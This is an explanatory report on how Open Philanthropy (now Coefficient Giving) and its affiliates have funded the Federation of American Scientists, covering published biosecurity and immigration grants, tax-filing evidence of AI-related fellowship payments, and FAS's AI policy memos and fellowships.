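# Open Philanthropy grants to the Federation of American Scientists for emerging-technology policy

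## Who gives the money, who receives it, and how does a grant work?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that develops science and technology proposals and tries to get government to adopt them. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has funded FAS since at least 2020. Its published grants to FAS are for biosecurity and high-skilled immigration. FAS also works on AI policy, but it is harder to establish how much of that work Open Philanthropy has funded, partly because of how the two organisations are structured and how money passes between them.

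### The Federation of American Scientists

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It took its present name early in 1946, hoping to attract supporters from outside atomic science, according to an archived FAS history, *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. FAS still works on nuclear weapons, and its Nuclear Information Project tracks the world's arsenals using satellite images and budget documents. But it now lists its issue areas as emerging technology, climate and environment, global risk, state and local innovation, and government capacity. It also runs the Day One Project, which turns outsiders' ideas into policy memos.

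FAS does a good deal besides policy writing. Its Talent Hub recruits scientists and engineers for temporary posts in federal agencies. The *FAS Annual Report 2023* lists 71 such fellows placed that year and a deal to place 35 more in the Department of Agriculture over five years. The Agriculture award was the largest federal grant in FAS's history, according to tax-return text on Impala's *Federation of American Scientists* page. The same return lists fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and administers money for projects that have no charity of their own. A payment to FAS may therefore fund a fellow at a federal agency or a sponsored project rather than FAS's own policy staff.

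US nonprofits report their finances each year on Form 990, a public tax return. FAS reported revenue of $29,395,631 and expenses of $27,219,867 for the year ending June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists* page, and was much larger than it had been five years earlier. Contributions, a category that includes government grants, made up 97.4% of the revenue.

| Year ending June | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
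|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 2022 | 28.9 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| 2024 | 29.4 | 27.2 |

FAS's expenses rise every year while its revenue fluctuates, probably because nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant as revenue when the donor commits to it, then spend it over time. Expenses are therefore the better guide to FAS's size, and a grant's share of a single year's revenue can be misleading. FAS's auditors also reported a material weakness in its internal controls for 2024, meaning a flaw that could prevent it from tracking its finances reliably. This does not necessarily mean that these totals are wrong.

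### The Day One Project

Daniel Correa, who had worked on innovation policy in the Obama White House, joined FAS in 2019 to launch its Day One Project. When FAS's president, Ali Nouri, left for the Biden administration in January 2021, Correa became acting president. *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer* records that the board then made the appointment permanent.

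Correa first aimed to have 100 science and technology proposals ready for whoever won the 2020 presidential election, usable from the first day in office. The project launched publicly in January 2020 with 15 sample ideas and an open call for more. People who submitted the best ideas would join a 45-day sprint with veteran policy experts, according to *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality*, an account by Luminary Labs, a consultancy whose chief executive attended. FAS also held off-the-record workshops with more than 250 former and serving policymakers.

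A 2021 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' *About the Day One Project* lists eight partners: Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Schmidt Futures, the Chan Zuckerberg Foundation, and the Kavli, Kauffman, Moore, Lemelson and Ford foundations. The project therefore had other backers early on, though the list gives no sums. Open Philanthropy is not on the list, but the list may be incomplete, so this does not rule out a contribution.

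People can submit ideas to FAS through its Open Call, which runs all year and which staff review monthly, or through accelerators and sprints, which take a group of authors through one topic on a fixed schedule. All applicants have to describe the problem, explain why it is urgent, and name the decision-maker who could act and the steps that person would take. Accepted authors agree a timetable with a staff contact and revise their drafts in written exchanges with FAS's team, and sometimes they must also complete training. The Federation of American Scientists' *Turning big ideas into real-world impact* gives the time commitment as a few hours a week for 4 to 12 weeks. The Open Call currently favours ideas about federal research funding and the scientific workforce, so a sprint would be a more natural route for a proposal on AI. One AI sprint, with a deadline in November 2025, offered authors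 a stipend after publication, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The finished memo is meant for an official to act on. *Day One Project*, an older Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page, limited memos to two to three pages and under 1,000 words. The memos shown there had reading times of 6 to 12 minutes, so FAS evidently did not enforce the limit.

Because publishing a memo does not put it in front of anyone with power, FAS teaches authors to work out who can make the change, introduces them to people who might act on their memos, and encourages them to ask for meetings. Its favourite example is Lauren Shum, an engineer who wrote a 2021 memo on lead pollution from small aircraft and took it to officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In October 2023 the EPA finalised an endangerment finding, the formal judgement that a pollutant threatens public health,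 which clears the way for regulation. FAS's Erica Goldman presents this as a case of a memo becoming policy in *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs*, a Winter 2024 essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Correa, writing for FAS in March 2024, claimed only that the memo had laid part of the groundwork. Both work for FAS, and neither weighs the memo against other pressures on the agency, so while the case is good evidence of how a memo reaches officials, it is weak evidence of how much memos affect policy.

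The project had published more than 300 memos by then, according to Goldman. Correa reported that 18 accelerators with 183 participants had produced 132 memos and recommendations.

FAS calls this way of working policy entrepreneurship. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term "policy entrepreneur" in the 1980s for people who invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in a proposal, and who push it when an election, a budget or a crisis creates an opportunity. Kingdon was describing people already working in Washington, whereas FAS treats the same behaviour as a set of skills it can teach experts, so that they can shape a proposal and take it to decision-makers themselves. *Policy Entrepreneurship to Address Today's Biggest Challenges* (Wilson, 2024) describes a six-month, part-time fellowship that FAS has run with the Aspen Institute to teach these skills, with a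 $5,000 stipend. FAS also applies the phrase to its own staff's work in every field it covers, from wildfire to medical devices, so a funder could pay for a lot of "policy entrepreneurship" at FAS without paying for the Day One Project.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Tuna and Moskovitz founded Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. They soon partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a project called GiveWell Labs, which was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to Open Philanthropy's own history. The project became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

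Good Ventures provided the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff decided where it should go. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director says the organisation was "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Tuna chairs both the Good Ventures Foundation and the company that employs most of the grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz sits on both boards.

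Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, reflecting a move towards other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that by that point in 2025. These sums are still small compared with the more than $4 billion it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give since it began. For grants from the early 2020s, it is therefore fair to treat Open Philanthropy as choosing the grants and Good Ventures as funding them, even if a few other donors contributed.

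### Charities, advocacy bodies and the two Action Funds

FAS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it must limit its lobbying and stay out of election campaigns. A social welfare organisation, covered by section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and do some electoral work, but its donors get no charitable deduction. An organisation that wants both sets of advantages runs two legal entities with separate accounts, so that deductible gifts do not subsidise unlimited lobbying.

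In tax law, lobbying means only attempts to influence legislation, such as asking a senator to vote for a bill. Advising an agency on how to use its existing powers generally doesn't count, so a charity can publish hundreds of memos aimed at federal departments. Charities can also do some lobbying. Under the tax code's optional spending test, a charity with FAS's 2024 expenses could spend up to $1 million a year on it.

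Private foundations such as Good Ventures Foundation face a stricter rule and cannot earmark a grant for lobbying without paying a penalty tax. A funder that wants to support lobbying has to do so another way. In a 2017 post, Coefficient Giving, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, said it had organised itself as a limited liability company rather than a foundation partly for this kind of flexibility. It wanted its staff to be free to recommend gifts to 501(c)(4)s where these looked as cost-effective as gifts to charities, despite the worse tax treatment.

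The funder and FAS each have an affiliated Action Fund. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, now the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, is the funder's 501(c)(4) and gives money away. Tuna is its president, and it had expenses of $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* page. The FAS Action Fund, on the receiving side, is a separate advocacy body affiliated with FAS, so a grant to it is not a grant to FAS. As a 501(c)(4), the funder's Action Fund may give to ordinary charities as well as advocacy bodies.

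### From first conversation to tax return

The funder, rather than an applicant, usually starts the grant process. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator finds a promising organisation, talks to it, and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator looks into the grant more fully, asking what the organisation would do with the money, what could go wrong, and how it would use a larger or smaller sum. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The document describes current practice, so some details may have been different in earlier years.

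The investigator then makes the case in writing to a manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. Over 99.5% of grants approved at this stage go on to receive money. Renewals of a similar size can skip the first note, and certain senior staff control a small pool of "discretionary" money outside the standard approval process.

The company that employs the investigator then sends a formal recommendation to a separate legal entity, which does its own checks and generally makes the payment. For US nonprofits other than universities, the median wait from formal approval to payment was 22 days in 2024. Afterwards, the investigator checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months, but the grantee does not normally have to write a report. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation.

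The paying entity matters a great deal to anyone tracing the money later. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, from before the name change, lists the usual payer as a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction, and then advises the charity on which grants to make. In other cases the payer was Good Ventures, the Action Fund, or a small 501(c)(3) also named Open Philanthropy.

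After payment, a grant may be listed in Open Philanthropy's public grants database with its recipient, amount, date and purpose. Most entries before September 2016 included a detailed explanation, but Open Philanthropy then stopped writing one by default. It also reserved the right to delay publishing even the basic facts of grants it considered sensitive, though it expected to do so rarely. Since Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, each of its funds has presented its own featured grants in place of the central database. A missing entry is therefore some evidence that no grant exists, but not proof.

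Grants also appear on the payer's tax return. Good Ventures Foundation is a private foundation, so it files Form 990-PF, which lists every grant it paid that year with the recipient, amount and stated purpose. The dates and amounts may differ from those in the database because a foundation can pay one grant in instalments over several years. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's Form 990 also names recipients, but it combines the grants of all its donors, so it does not show which donor recommended a payment to FAS. The public version of FAS's own return does not identify the donor either, because it omits donors' names.

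## Which grants to FAS has Open Philanthropy published?

Open Philanthropy has published at least four grants to FAS, totaling $1,607,150. Two were for biosecurity and two for high-skilled immigration, meaning the visas and green cards that let foreign scientists, engineers and company founders work in the United States. No published grant for AI policy, the Day One Project or policy entrepreneurship has been found.

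| Date | Amount | Term | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $175,000 | Not stated | Biosecurity | Study of a science advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention |
| July 2021 | $600,000 | Two years | Immigration | High-skilled immigration policy |
| August 2021 | $480,000 | Two years | Biosecurity | Fellowship on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| February 2023 | $352,150 | Two years | Immigration | High-skilled immigration reform |
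| **Total** | **$1,607,150** | | | |

Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the 2023 grant in January 2025, nearly two years after making it, so $352,150 may not be the sum it first approved.

These grants made up a larger share of FAS's spending in 2021 than they did later. If FAS spent the two 2021 grants evenly, they came to $540,000 a year, or about 6% of its expenses in the year ending June 2022. Both had nearly run out by July 2023. That left the 2023 grant, which at about $176,000 a year was less than 1% of FAS's expenses in the year ending June 2024.

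### The biosecurity grants

Open Philanthropy gave FAS $175,000 to "investigate the merits" of creating a standing board of scientists to advise members of the Biological Weapons Convention on new technology. The convention is a 1972 treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It had no such board at the time of the grant, although the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons has one. As described, the grant was for a study of the idea, not a campaign to create the board. Good Ventures also lists the grant on its website, which suggests that it supplied the money.

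In December 2022 the treaty's members agreed to work toward establishing a mechanism for reviewing scientific and technological advances, so governments were considering the question FAS had taken on. But they had been discussing versions of the idea since well before 2020, and their agreement is not much evidence that FAS's study influenced them.

The second biosecurity grant, $480,000 over two years, paid for a fellowship. Open Philanthropy described it as following the September 2020 support, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie was the investigator for both. Open Philanthropy did not name the fellows or say how many there would be. It also did not specify whether they would work at FAS or in government, and FAS has fellows of both kinds. After benefits and overheads, $240,000 a year would probably have covered only one to three full-time people.

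FAS staff reviewed the descriptions of both biosecurity grants and the 2021 immigration grant before Open Philanthropy published them. The descriptions are therefore a good guide to what the two organisations agreed the money was for, but they do not show what the grants achieved. Open Philanthropy does not normally require grantees to write reports, so there may be no public account of what FAS produced with each grant.

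### The immigration grants

In July 2021, Open Philanthropy granted FAS $600,000 to support "work on high-skilled immigration policy", but did not list any proposals. Emily Oehlsen and Alexander Berger investigated the grant.

FAS gave more detail about its immigration work five months later. FAS's *High-skilled Immigration Policy* (2021) reviews what it had done over the previous two years, in six areas:

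- **Startup founders.** FAS wanted to strengthen the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets some founders stay in the country temporarily to build their companies.
- **Unused green cards.** Congress caps the number of green cards each year, and those the government fails to issue can go to waste. FAS argued for "recapturing" them to shorten the backlog.
- **AI experts.** FAS studied how accomplishments in AI research could count towards various skilled visas.
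- **Homeland Security.** It examined the department's immigration procedures and budgets.
- **H-1B fees.** The H-1B is the main temporary visa for skilled workers. FAS wanted to enlarge an account that uses part of the application fees to pay for science education and job training for Americans.
- **Schedule A.** This is the Labor Department's list of occupations in which it has already accepted that US workers are scarce. Employers hiring for a listed occupation can skip the usual test of the labour market when they sponsor someone for a green card. FAS encouraged the government to use the list to bring in workers faster.

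This list is better evidence of the programme Open Philanthropy chose to support than of what its grant added. FAS did not name a funder for any of the work, and about 19 of the 24 months under review came before the July 2021 grant. For example, the Department of Homeland Security dropped a plan to abolish the entrepreneur rule in May 2021, two months before the grant.

The AI item is the closest any of the published grants comes to AI policy. Some skilled visas, such as the O-1A, require proof of "extraordinary ability", and the standard evidence includes prizes, scholarly articles and high pay. An AI researcher known for conference papers and widely used code might be outstanding in the field and still have trouble meeting criteria written with older disciplines in mind. The immigration agency can fix this without Congress because it decides how to interpret its own criteria. In January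 2022, a month after FAS published its review, the agency issued guidance on how people in science and technology can qualify for the O-1A.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, while FAS's second immigration grant was running. In it, he told the Department of Homeland Security to modernise the visa routes open to AI experts, including the O-1A and the entrepreneur rule. He also told the Labor Department to ask the public whether AI and other technical occupations belonged on Schedule A. The department did so that December, but the administration left office in January 2025 without adding any AI occupations to the list.

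Recapturing green cards did require Congress to act. The House of Representatives included it in the Build Back Better bill in November 2021, but the Senate never passed that version, and the Inflation Reduction Act, the law that came out of the bill in 2022, left it out. None of the proposals on FAS's list is specifically for semiconductor workers, though several would have helped chip engineers as much as AI researchers.

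The government adopted, or at least took up, several ideas that FAS had worked on. It is much harder to judge how much credit FAS deserves, because many other organisations wanted the same things and Open Philanthropy funded some of them too. Open Philanthropy gave $1,223,935 over two years to the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, for research and advocacy on high-skilled immigration. That is about twice the size of FAS's 2021 grant, which also covered two years. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy also gave $1.1 million to the Fund for Global Talent Mobility, which it had first supported in October 2023. The Fund, led by the immigration lawyer Amy Nice, makes grants to groups that try to get more use out of existing visas such as the O-1, an approach much like that of FAS's work on AI experts.

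Open Philanthropy filed both of those grants under "innovation policy" but filed FAS's 2021 grant under "immigration policy", so a search for immigration grants by programme area could miss some of them.

### Could there be other published grants?

There could be more grants to FAS than the four known ones, the latest of which dates from February 2023. Coefficient Giving's funds now keep separate databases, and each contains "the vast majority" of the grants its fund has ever made, but not all of them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. From 2012 to mid-2025, the organisation also wrote a short page for most grants, and the descriptions of the FAS grants come from that period. A more recent grant might have only a line in a database.

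New entries usually appear within a few months, although Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. It occasionally combines similar grants into one entry, which could make a small payment to FAS hard to spot. It still leaves out a few grants when publishing them could endanger grantees or hamper their work, "especially if they're operating in sensitive political or legal environments". Policy work in Washington could fall under that exception, but nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving has applied it to FAS. It has published grants to FAS for work on immigration, a controversial subject.

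Sites that collect grants from several funders are convenient but can lag behind, so a grant missing from one, particularly a recent grant, may still be in the funder's own records. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) describes a site covering the main funders associated with effective altruism. The day it was announced, a reader noticed that the site showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, even though the page of one of the organisation's own funds listed newer ones. Foerster reported a fix within hours.

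If Coefficient Giving did fund the Day One Project, the most likely place to find the grant is its Abundance and Growth Fund, a $120 million fund launched in March 2025. Coefficient Giving says the fund's innovation policy work supports organisations that "identify and implement ideas to accelerate scientific and technological development", which would fit the Day One Project well. Jordan Dworkin, who leads the fund's innovation policy portfolio, previously led FAS's work on metascience, the study of how to make research work better, according to Coefficient Giving. Dworkin's move is not evidence of a grant, and a grant for AI safety or biosecurity would more likely come from a different fund.

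Open Philanthropy money can also reach FAS through an intermediary. When Open Philanthropy funds an organisation that makes its own grants, such as the Fund for Global Talent Mobility, its database names that organisation but not necessarily the final recipients. There is no sign that this fund paid FAS.

Tax filings are the strongest evidence that the published list is incomplete. Grantable, a grant-search service that compiles these filings, lists $1,807,003 from Good Ventures Foundation to FAS in 2022 and 2023, more than all four published grants combined. It also lists $1,011,000 to FAS from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2023.

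## What do tax filings add, including money for AI fellowships?

Tax filings show that Good Ventures Foundation paid FAS for fellowships connected to AI, a purpose that appears in none of the published grants to FAS. The foundation's Form 990-PF for July 2022 to June 2023 lists four payments:

| Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fellowship related to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $123,000 |
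| Fellowship support | $8,125 |
| Fellowship aligned with long-term societal impacts of AI and biosecurity | $204,119 |
| Fellowship aligned with long-term societal impacts of AI and biosecurity | $204,119 |
| **Total** | **$539,363** |

All four payments were for fellowships, not for the Day One Project or FAS's other policy work. Together they were about 3% of FAS's expenses that year and 0.17% of the $321 million in grants Good Ventures paid. The two payments of $204,119 each, $408,238 in total, are the only ones from Good Ventures to FAS known to include AI in their stated purpose.

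### Matching the payments to grants

The $123,000 payment is probably a later instalment of the $480,000 biosecurity grant from August 2021, since that grant covered two years and had an almost identical purpose. If so, adding the payment to the published total would count the same money twice.

The other payments take more work to place. Grantable counts seven payments from Good Ventures to FAS in 2022 and 2023. Four of them are in the return above, so the other three must be in another year's return. The grants that Open Philanthropy published in 2021 could explain most of that money:

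| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| All seven payments | $1,807,003 |
| Subtract the four payments in the year to June 2023 | −$539,363 |
| **Three payments left to find** | **$1,267,640** |
| Subtract the July 2021 immigration grant | −$600,000 |
| Subtract the rest of the August 2021 biosecurity grant ($480,000 − $123,000) | −$357,000 |
| **Still unexplained** | **$310,640** |

If this is right, Good Ventures made three payments in the year ending June 2022: the whole immigration grant, most of the biosecurity grant, and $310,640 for something else. The number of payments fits, which is encouraging, but this is still a guess about how Good Ventures divided the money. If the $123,000 had nothing to do with the August 2021 grant, the unexplained amount would be $187,640.

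The three payments could also be more recent. Grantable labels payments only by year, and the return for the year ending June 2023 uses the 2022 edition of the tax form, so "2022 and 2023" could mean July 2022 to June 2024. In that case, most or all of the $1,267,640 would be missing from Open Philanthropy's published grants, and some of it could be for AI.

The earlier year is more likely. Private foundations have to list grants they have approved but not yet paid, and Good Ventures listed $134.7 million of these in June 2023, with nothing for FAS. For the later year to be correct, it would have had to approve and pay more than $1.2 million in new grants to FAS over the next twelve months. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page shows that the foundation filed returns for both years, and the grant lists in those returns would show which year is correct.

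Open Philanthropy made a $352,150 immigration grant to FAS in February 2023, in the middle of the period the return covers. The return doesn't list an immigration grant to FAS among either the paid or the unpaid grants, so another entity probably paid it.

### Money from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund

The most obvious candidate is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which made two grants to FAS in 2023 totaling $1,011,000, according to Grantable. Immigration policy is one of the Action Fund's focus areas, and some of FAS's immigration proposals needed Congress to pass a law. If one of the two grants was the published immigration grant, the other was for $658,850, which matches no published grant to FAS.

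Grantable does not give a purpose for either grant. According to Grantable, the Action Fund's grantees may use its money for lobbying, research and public education. Its 2024 recipients included a cybersecurity bootcamp and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, so a payment from the Action Fund is only weak evidence that FAS used the money to lobby. The 2024 recipients also included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy, so the $658,850 could have been for AI, but it could equally have been for immigration or biosecurity.

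Grantable lists both grants under the tax number of FAS, the charity, but aggregators sometimes confuse organisations with similar names, and the FAS Action Fund would be easy to confuse with FAS. The recipient could be checked in the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's Form 990 for 2023, which should list the recipient and purpose of each grant.

If Grantable's figures are correct, Open Philanthropy and its affiliates gave FAS about $3.0 million between 2020 and 2023, nearly twice the published total. This includes the seven Good Ventures payments, the two Action Fund grants and the $175,000 biosecurity grant from September 2020. It assumes that Good Ventures paid both 2021 grants and that the Action Fund paid the 2023 immigration grant. If another entity paid the immigration grant, the total would be closer to $3.3 million.

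The Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosted a donor-advised fund that paid some of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. The foundation made five grants to FAS between 2020 and 2024, totaling $1,615,500. Open Philanthropy's September 2020 grant may be one of them, because Grantable shows no Good Ventures payments to FAS before 2022. But any of the five could have come from another donor, and the stated purposes can be too vague to tell. For example, the foundation described a $333,000 grant in 2024 only as "International Development".

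### The Technology Policy Fellowship

The two AI and biosecurity payments were probably part of the Technology Policy Fellowship, a programme that Open Philanthropy launched in 2021. It trained people for policy careers and helped them find full-time positions in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in the Washington area. Open Philanthropy said placements lasted 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term. Applicants did not need policy experience.

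In the launch announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy said it wanted more people working where US policy overlapped with its "longtermism-motivated work", especially on AI and biosecurity. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy also sought applicants interested in "the long-term societal impacts of AI, biosecurity, and related emerging technologies", which is very close to the purpose Good Ventures gave for the two payments to FAS.

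Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 towards the 2022 class. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* describes this as a single January 2022 award covering grants to fellows and some of their host organisations, along with other costs. If FAS's payments came out of this award, that would explain why they are not listed separately among the published grants.

Open Philanthropy named 15 fellows in that class, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, two to Congress and three to federal agencies. FAS was not one of the think tanks. Good Ventures' tax return shows how the money probably reached each group:

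- **Think tanks.** Nine of the ten fellows received money directly from Good Ventures. All seven of their host think tanks, or the universities that house them, also received payments for fellowships. The tenth fellow was at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which received $27,472 for a "fellowship related to AI risks".
- **Congress.** Both fellows received money directly.
- **Federal agencies.** None of the three fellows appears among the individuals Good Ventures paid.

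Someone else must have been paying the three agency fellows, and it may well have been FAS. US law generally forbids private parties from supplementing a federal official's salary for government work. But under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or qualifying nonprofit can lend an employee to an agency and keep paying them. FAS's Talent Hub was already placing dozens of fellows in federal agencies.

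The link is more direct for one of the three, Lisa Einstein, who was the class's AI fellow at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks and infrastructure. GovConWire's *CISA Names Lisa Einstein as Chief AI Officer; Jen Easterly Quoted* (2024) reports that Einstein's LinkedIn profile also lists a position as a staff fellow at FAS. The article does not date that position, but it would make sense if FAS employed Einstein during the CISA placement.

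The other two agency fellows worked on biosecurity, one at the Department of Health and Human Services and one at the Department of Defense. Good Ventures also paid the University of Maryland $312,959 for a "fellowship related to technology and national security", which may have covered the Defense Department fellow. If it did, FAS would have had two equal payments and two fellows, one in AI and one in biosecurity.

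The amounts are plausible too. The fellows Good Ventures paid directly received between $39,525 and $118,265 each. An employer would also have to cover payroll taxes, benefits and overhead, so $204,119 could pay for one fellow for a year or somewhat longer.

If this reconstruction is right, only about half of the $408,238 was for AI, and that half paid for a person working at CISA, not for FAS to write its own AI proposals. But the two equal payments could instead have been instalments for the same group of fellows, in which case the split between AI and biosecurity is unknown.

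### Horizon's payment to FAS

Open Philanthropy no longer runs the fellowship, and its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page now refers people to its career development funding. The successor programme is at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that also places fellows in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

Horizon paid FAS $543,982 in 2023, according to Grantable, which lists no purpose. FAS probably used the money to employ some of Horizon's agency fellows, as it seems to have done for the earlier programme. At $204,119 per fellow, the payment would cover two or three people for a year. Horizon may have paid FAS for something else, though, and not all Horizon fellows work on AI.

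Open Philanthropy's connection to this payment is indirect. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11,837,990 in the year ending June 2023, but as general support, which Horizon could spend as it chose. The $3.0 million estimate therefore excludes Horizon's payment to FAS. Still, looking only at Open Philanthropy's grants to FAS could understate the reach of its money, because a fellow at a federal agency could be employed by FAS and sponsored by Horizon, with a salary that originally came from Good Ventures.

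Two other organisations that Good Ventures funded also made small grants to FAS in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute gave $30,000 in general support, and Effective Ventures Foundation USA gave $26,078 for "reducing existential risks".

### Should a funder pay for people who work in government?

Some critics object to such arrangements because they let a private donor influence who advises the government. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Critics worried that the fellows would focus officials on speculative catastrophes instead of harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also worried that rules meant to prevent catastrophes, such as licences for advanced AI, would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz was an early investor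 in one of those companies, Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that they were using the fellows to steer policy. There is a reasonable case for the fellowships, since government offices often struggle to hire technical experts and can decline a fellow they don't want. The model also had precedents. The Technology Policy Fellowship account on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the programme to TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which place technical experts in government.

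But according to the same account, the programme differed in that it especially wanted fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's concern with how a few technologies could affect the long-term future. This supports part of the critics' argument, because a funder that selects people who already share its priorities doesn't need to tell them what to do. Such selection can affect which issues get attention in an office, even if every fellow acts independently and in good faith.

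It is harder to know how much the funding affects decisions. A fellowship can lead to an influential position. CISA made Einstein its chief AI officer in August 2024, about two years after the placement began. But Einstein had also served as executive director of CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, and the agency's director credited Einstein's work there for the promotion. Einstein's success is not evidence that the funder changed the agency's policy.

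Bordelon's article was about Horizon's network, not FAS's fellowships, but FAS had faced similar criticism about conflicts of interest over a different donor. In December 2022, Alex Thompson reported in Politico that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and an investor in AI, was helping to pay for more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration through FAS. The story is evidence that private money helped fund government jobs through FAS, but the money was Schmidt's, not Open Philanthropy's.

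## What AI policy work has FAS produced, and who paid for it?

FAS has published more than 30 memos on AI policy since 2024, on subjects ranging from school software to nuclear weapons, and is now training its second group of AI safety fellows. The largest known grant for its AI work is $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies. No known source names Open Philanthropy as a funder of any of this work or identifies who pays for the AI safety fellowship.

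### Proposals for Congress

Day One Project memos had mostly recommended action by federal agencies. In early 2024 FAS wanted AI proposals for Congress, which had held many hearings on AI but passed none of the broad bills before it. *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* invited "bipartisan and pragmatic" ideas and offered $1,500 for each accepted proposal. Work was due to begin in mid-April, with authors spending three to four hours a week on their proposals and FAS staff advising them. FAS hoped the authors would then pitch the results to congressional staff.

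*New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024) groups the sprint's 15 memos by theme, with six on education, four on research and innovation, three on public trust and safety, and two on healthcare. Only a few addressed risks close to the catastrophic ones that Open Philanthropy worries about. One proposed an early warning system for AI-powered threats to national security, and another proposed a legal safe harbour for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

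FAS published a third memo, on reporting AI incidents to the government, which came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint* (Robusto, 2024). The Open Philanthropy Action Fund funded ARI that year, so Open Philanthropy's money may have helped pay the memo's author without any grant to FAS.

It is hard to tell what the sprint achieved. In September 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that a House committee had advanced three AI bills that FAS had endorsed, on research, small businesses and education. FAS's endorsement is not evidence that any of the 15 memos led to legislation. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*, FAS claims that its AI safety proposals have shaped government policy, but does not say which proposals or policies.

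FAS later published AI memos for the administration taking office in 2025. The memos in *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond* include an agenda for protecting children and a plan to help readers trace AI-generated text. Under that plan, AI companies would let search engines index the output of their free models, so that a reader could look up a suspicious passage. FAS also ran a sprint on AI and clean energy in 2025.

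### The AI safety fellowship

The main product of a sprint is a memo, while FAS's Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship is meant to help people get their ideas adopted. The fellowship's January–June 2025 round was the first devoted entirely to AI safety.

The Aspen Institute's Tech Policy Hub trained the fellows and helped each one plan how to get a proposal implemented. According to FAS's call for applicants, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, fellows worked about five hours a week for the usual $5,000 stipend and could receive a $1,000 merit award. They had to complete at least three pieces of work to advance their idea and keep a record of the people they met. FAS gave preference to people who had already written for the Day One Project or taken part in a sprint, so the fellowship was partly a second stage for existing authors.

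Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025), in *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, present six fellows and the memos they wrote, which included proposals for:

- a national centre to assess advanced AI systems independently and coordinate the response to emergencies
- a grant programme, coordinated by CISA, to help state and local governments deal with AI
- a way to assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications
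- faster progress in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally.

Several of the memos present safety as a way to speed up adoption and keep the United States ahead in AI. That was probably an easier argument to make to the Trump administration than a case for new restrictions.

The current fellowship runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027, with the same stipend and weekly hours as before. The 2026 call, also titled *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, does not mention Aspen, and FAS's own staff provide the training. Every fellow must now publish a memo. The programme includes a retreat in California and a final event in Washington, where fellows will present their memos to policymakers.

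The call also focuses more narrowly on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. FAS asked for proposals on subjects such as cybersecurity, controls on computing power, the spread of models that anyone can download, and "catastrophic risks stemming from AI". These subjects are much closer to Open Philanthropy's interests than most of those in the 2024 sprint.

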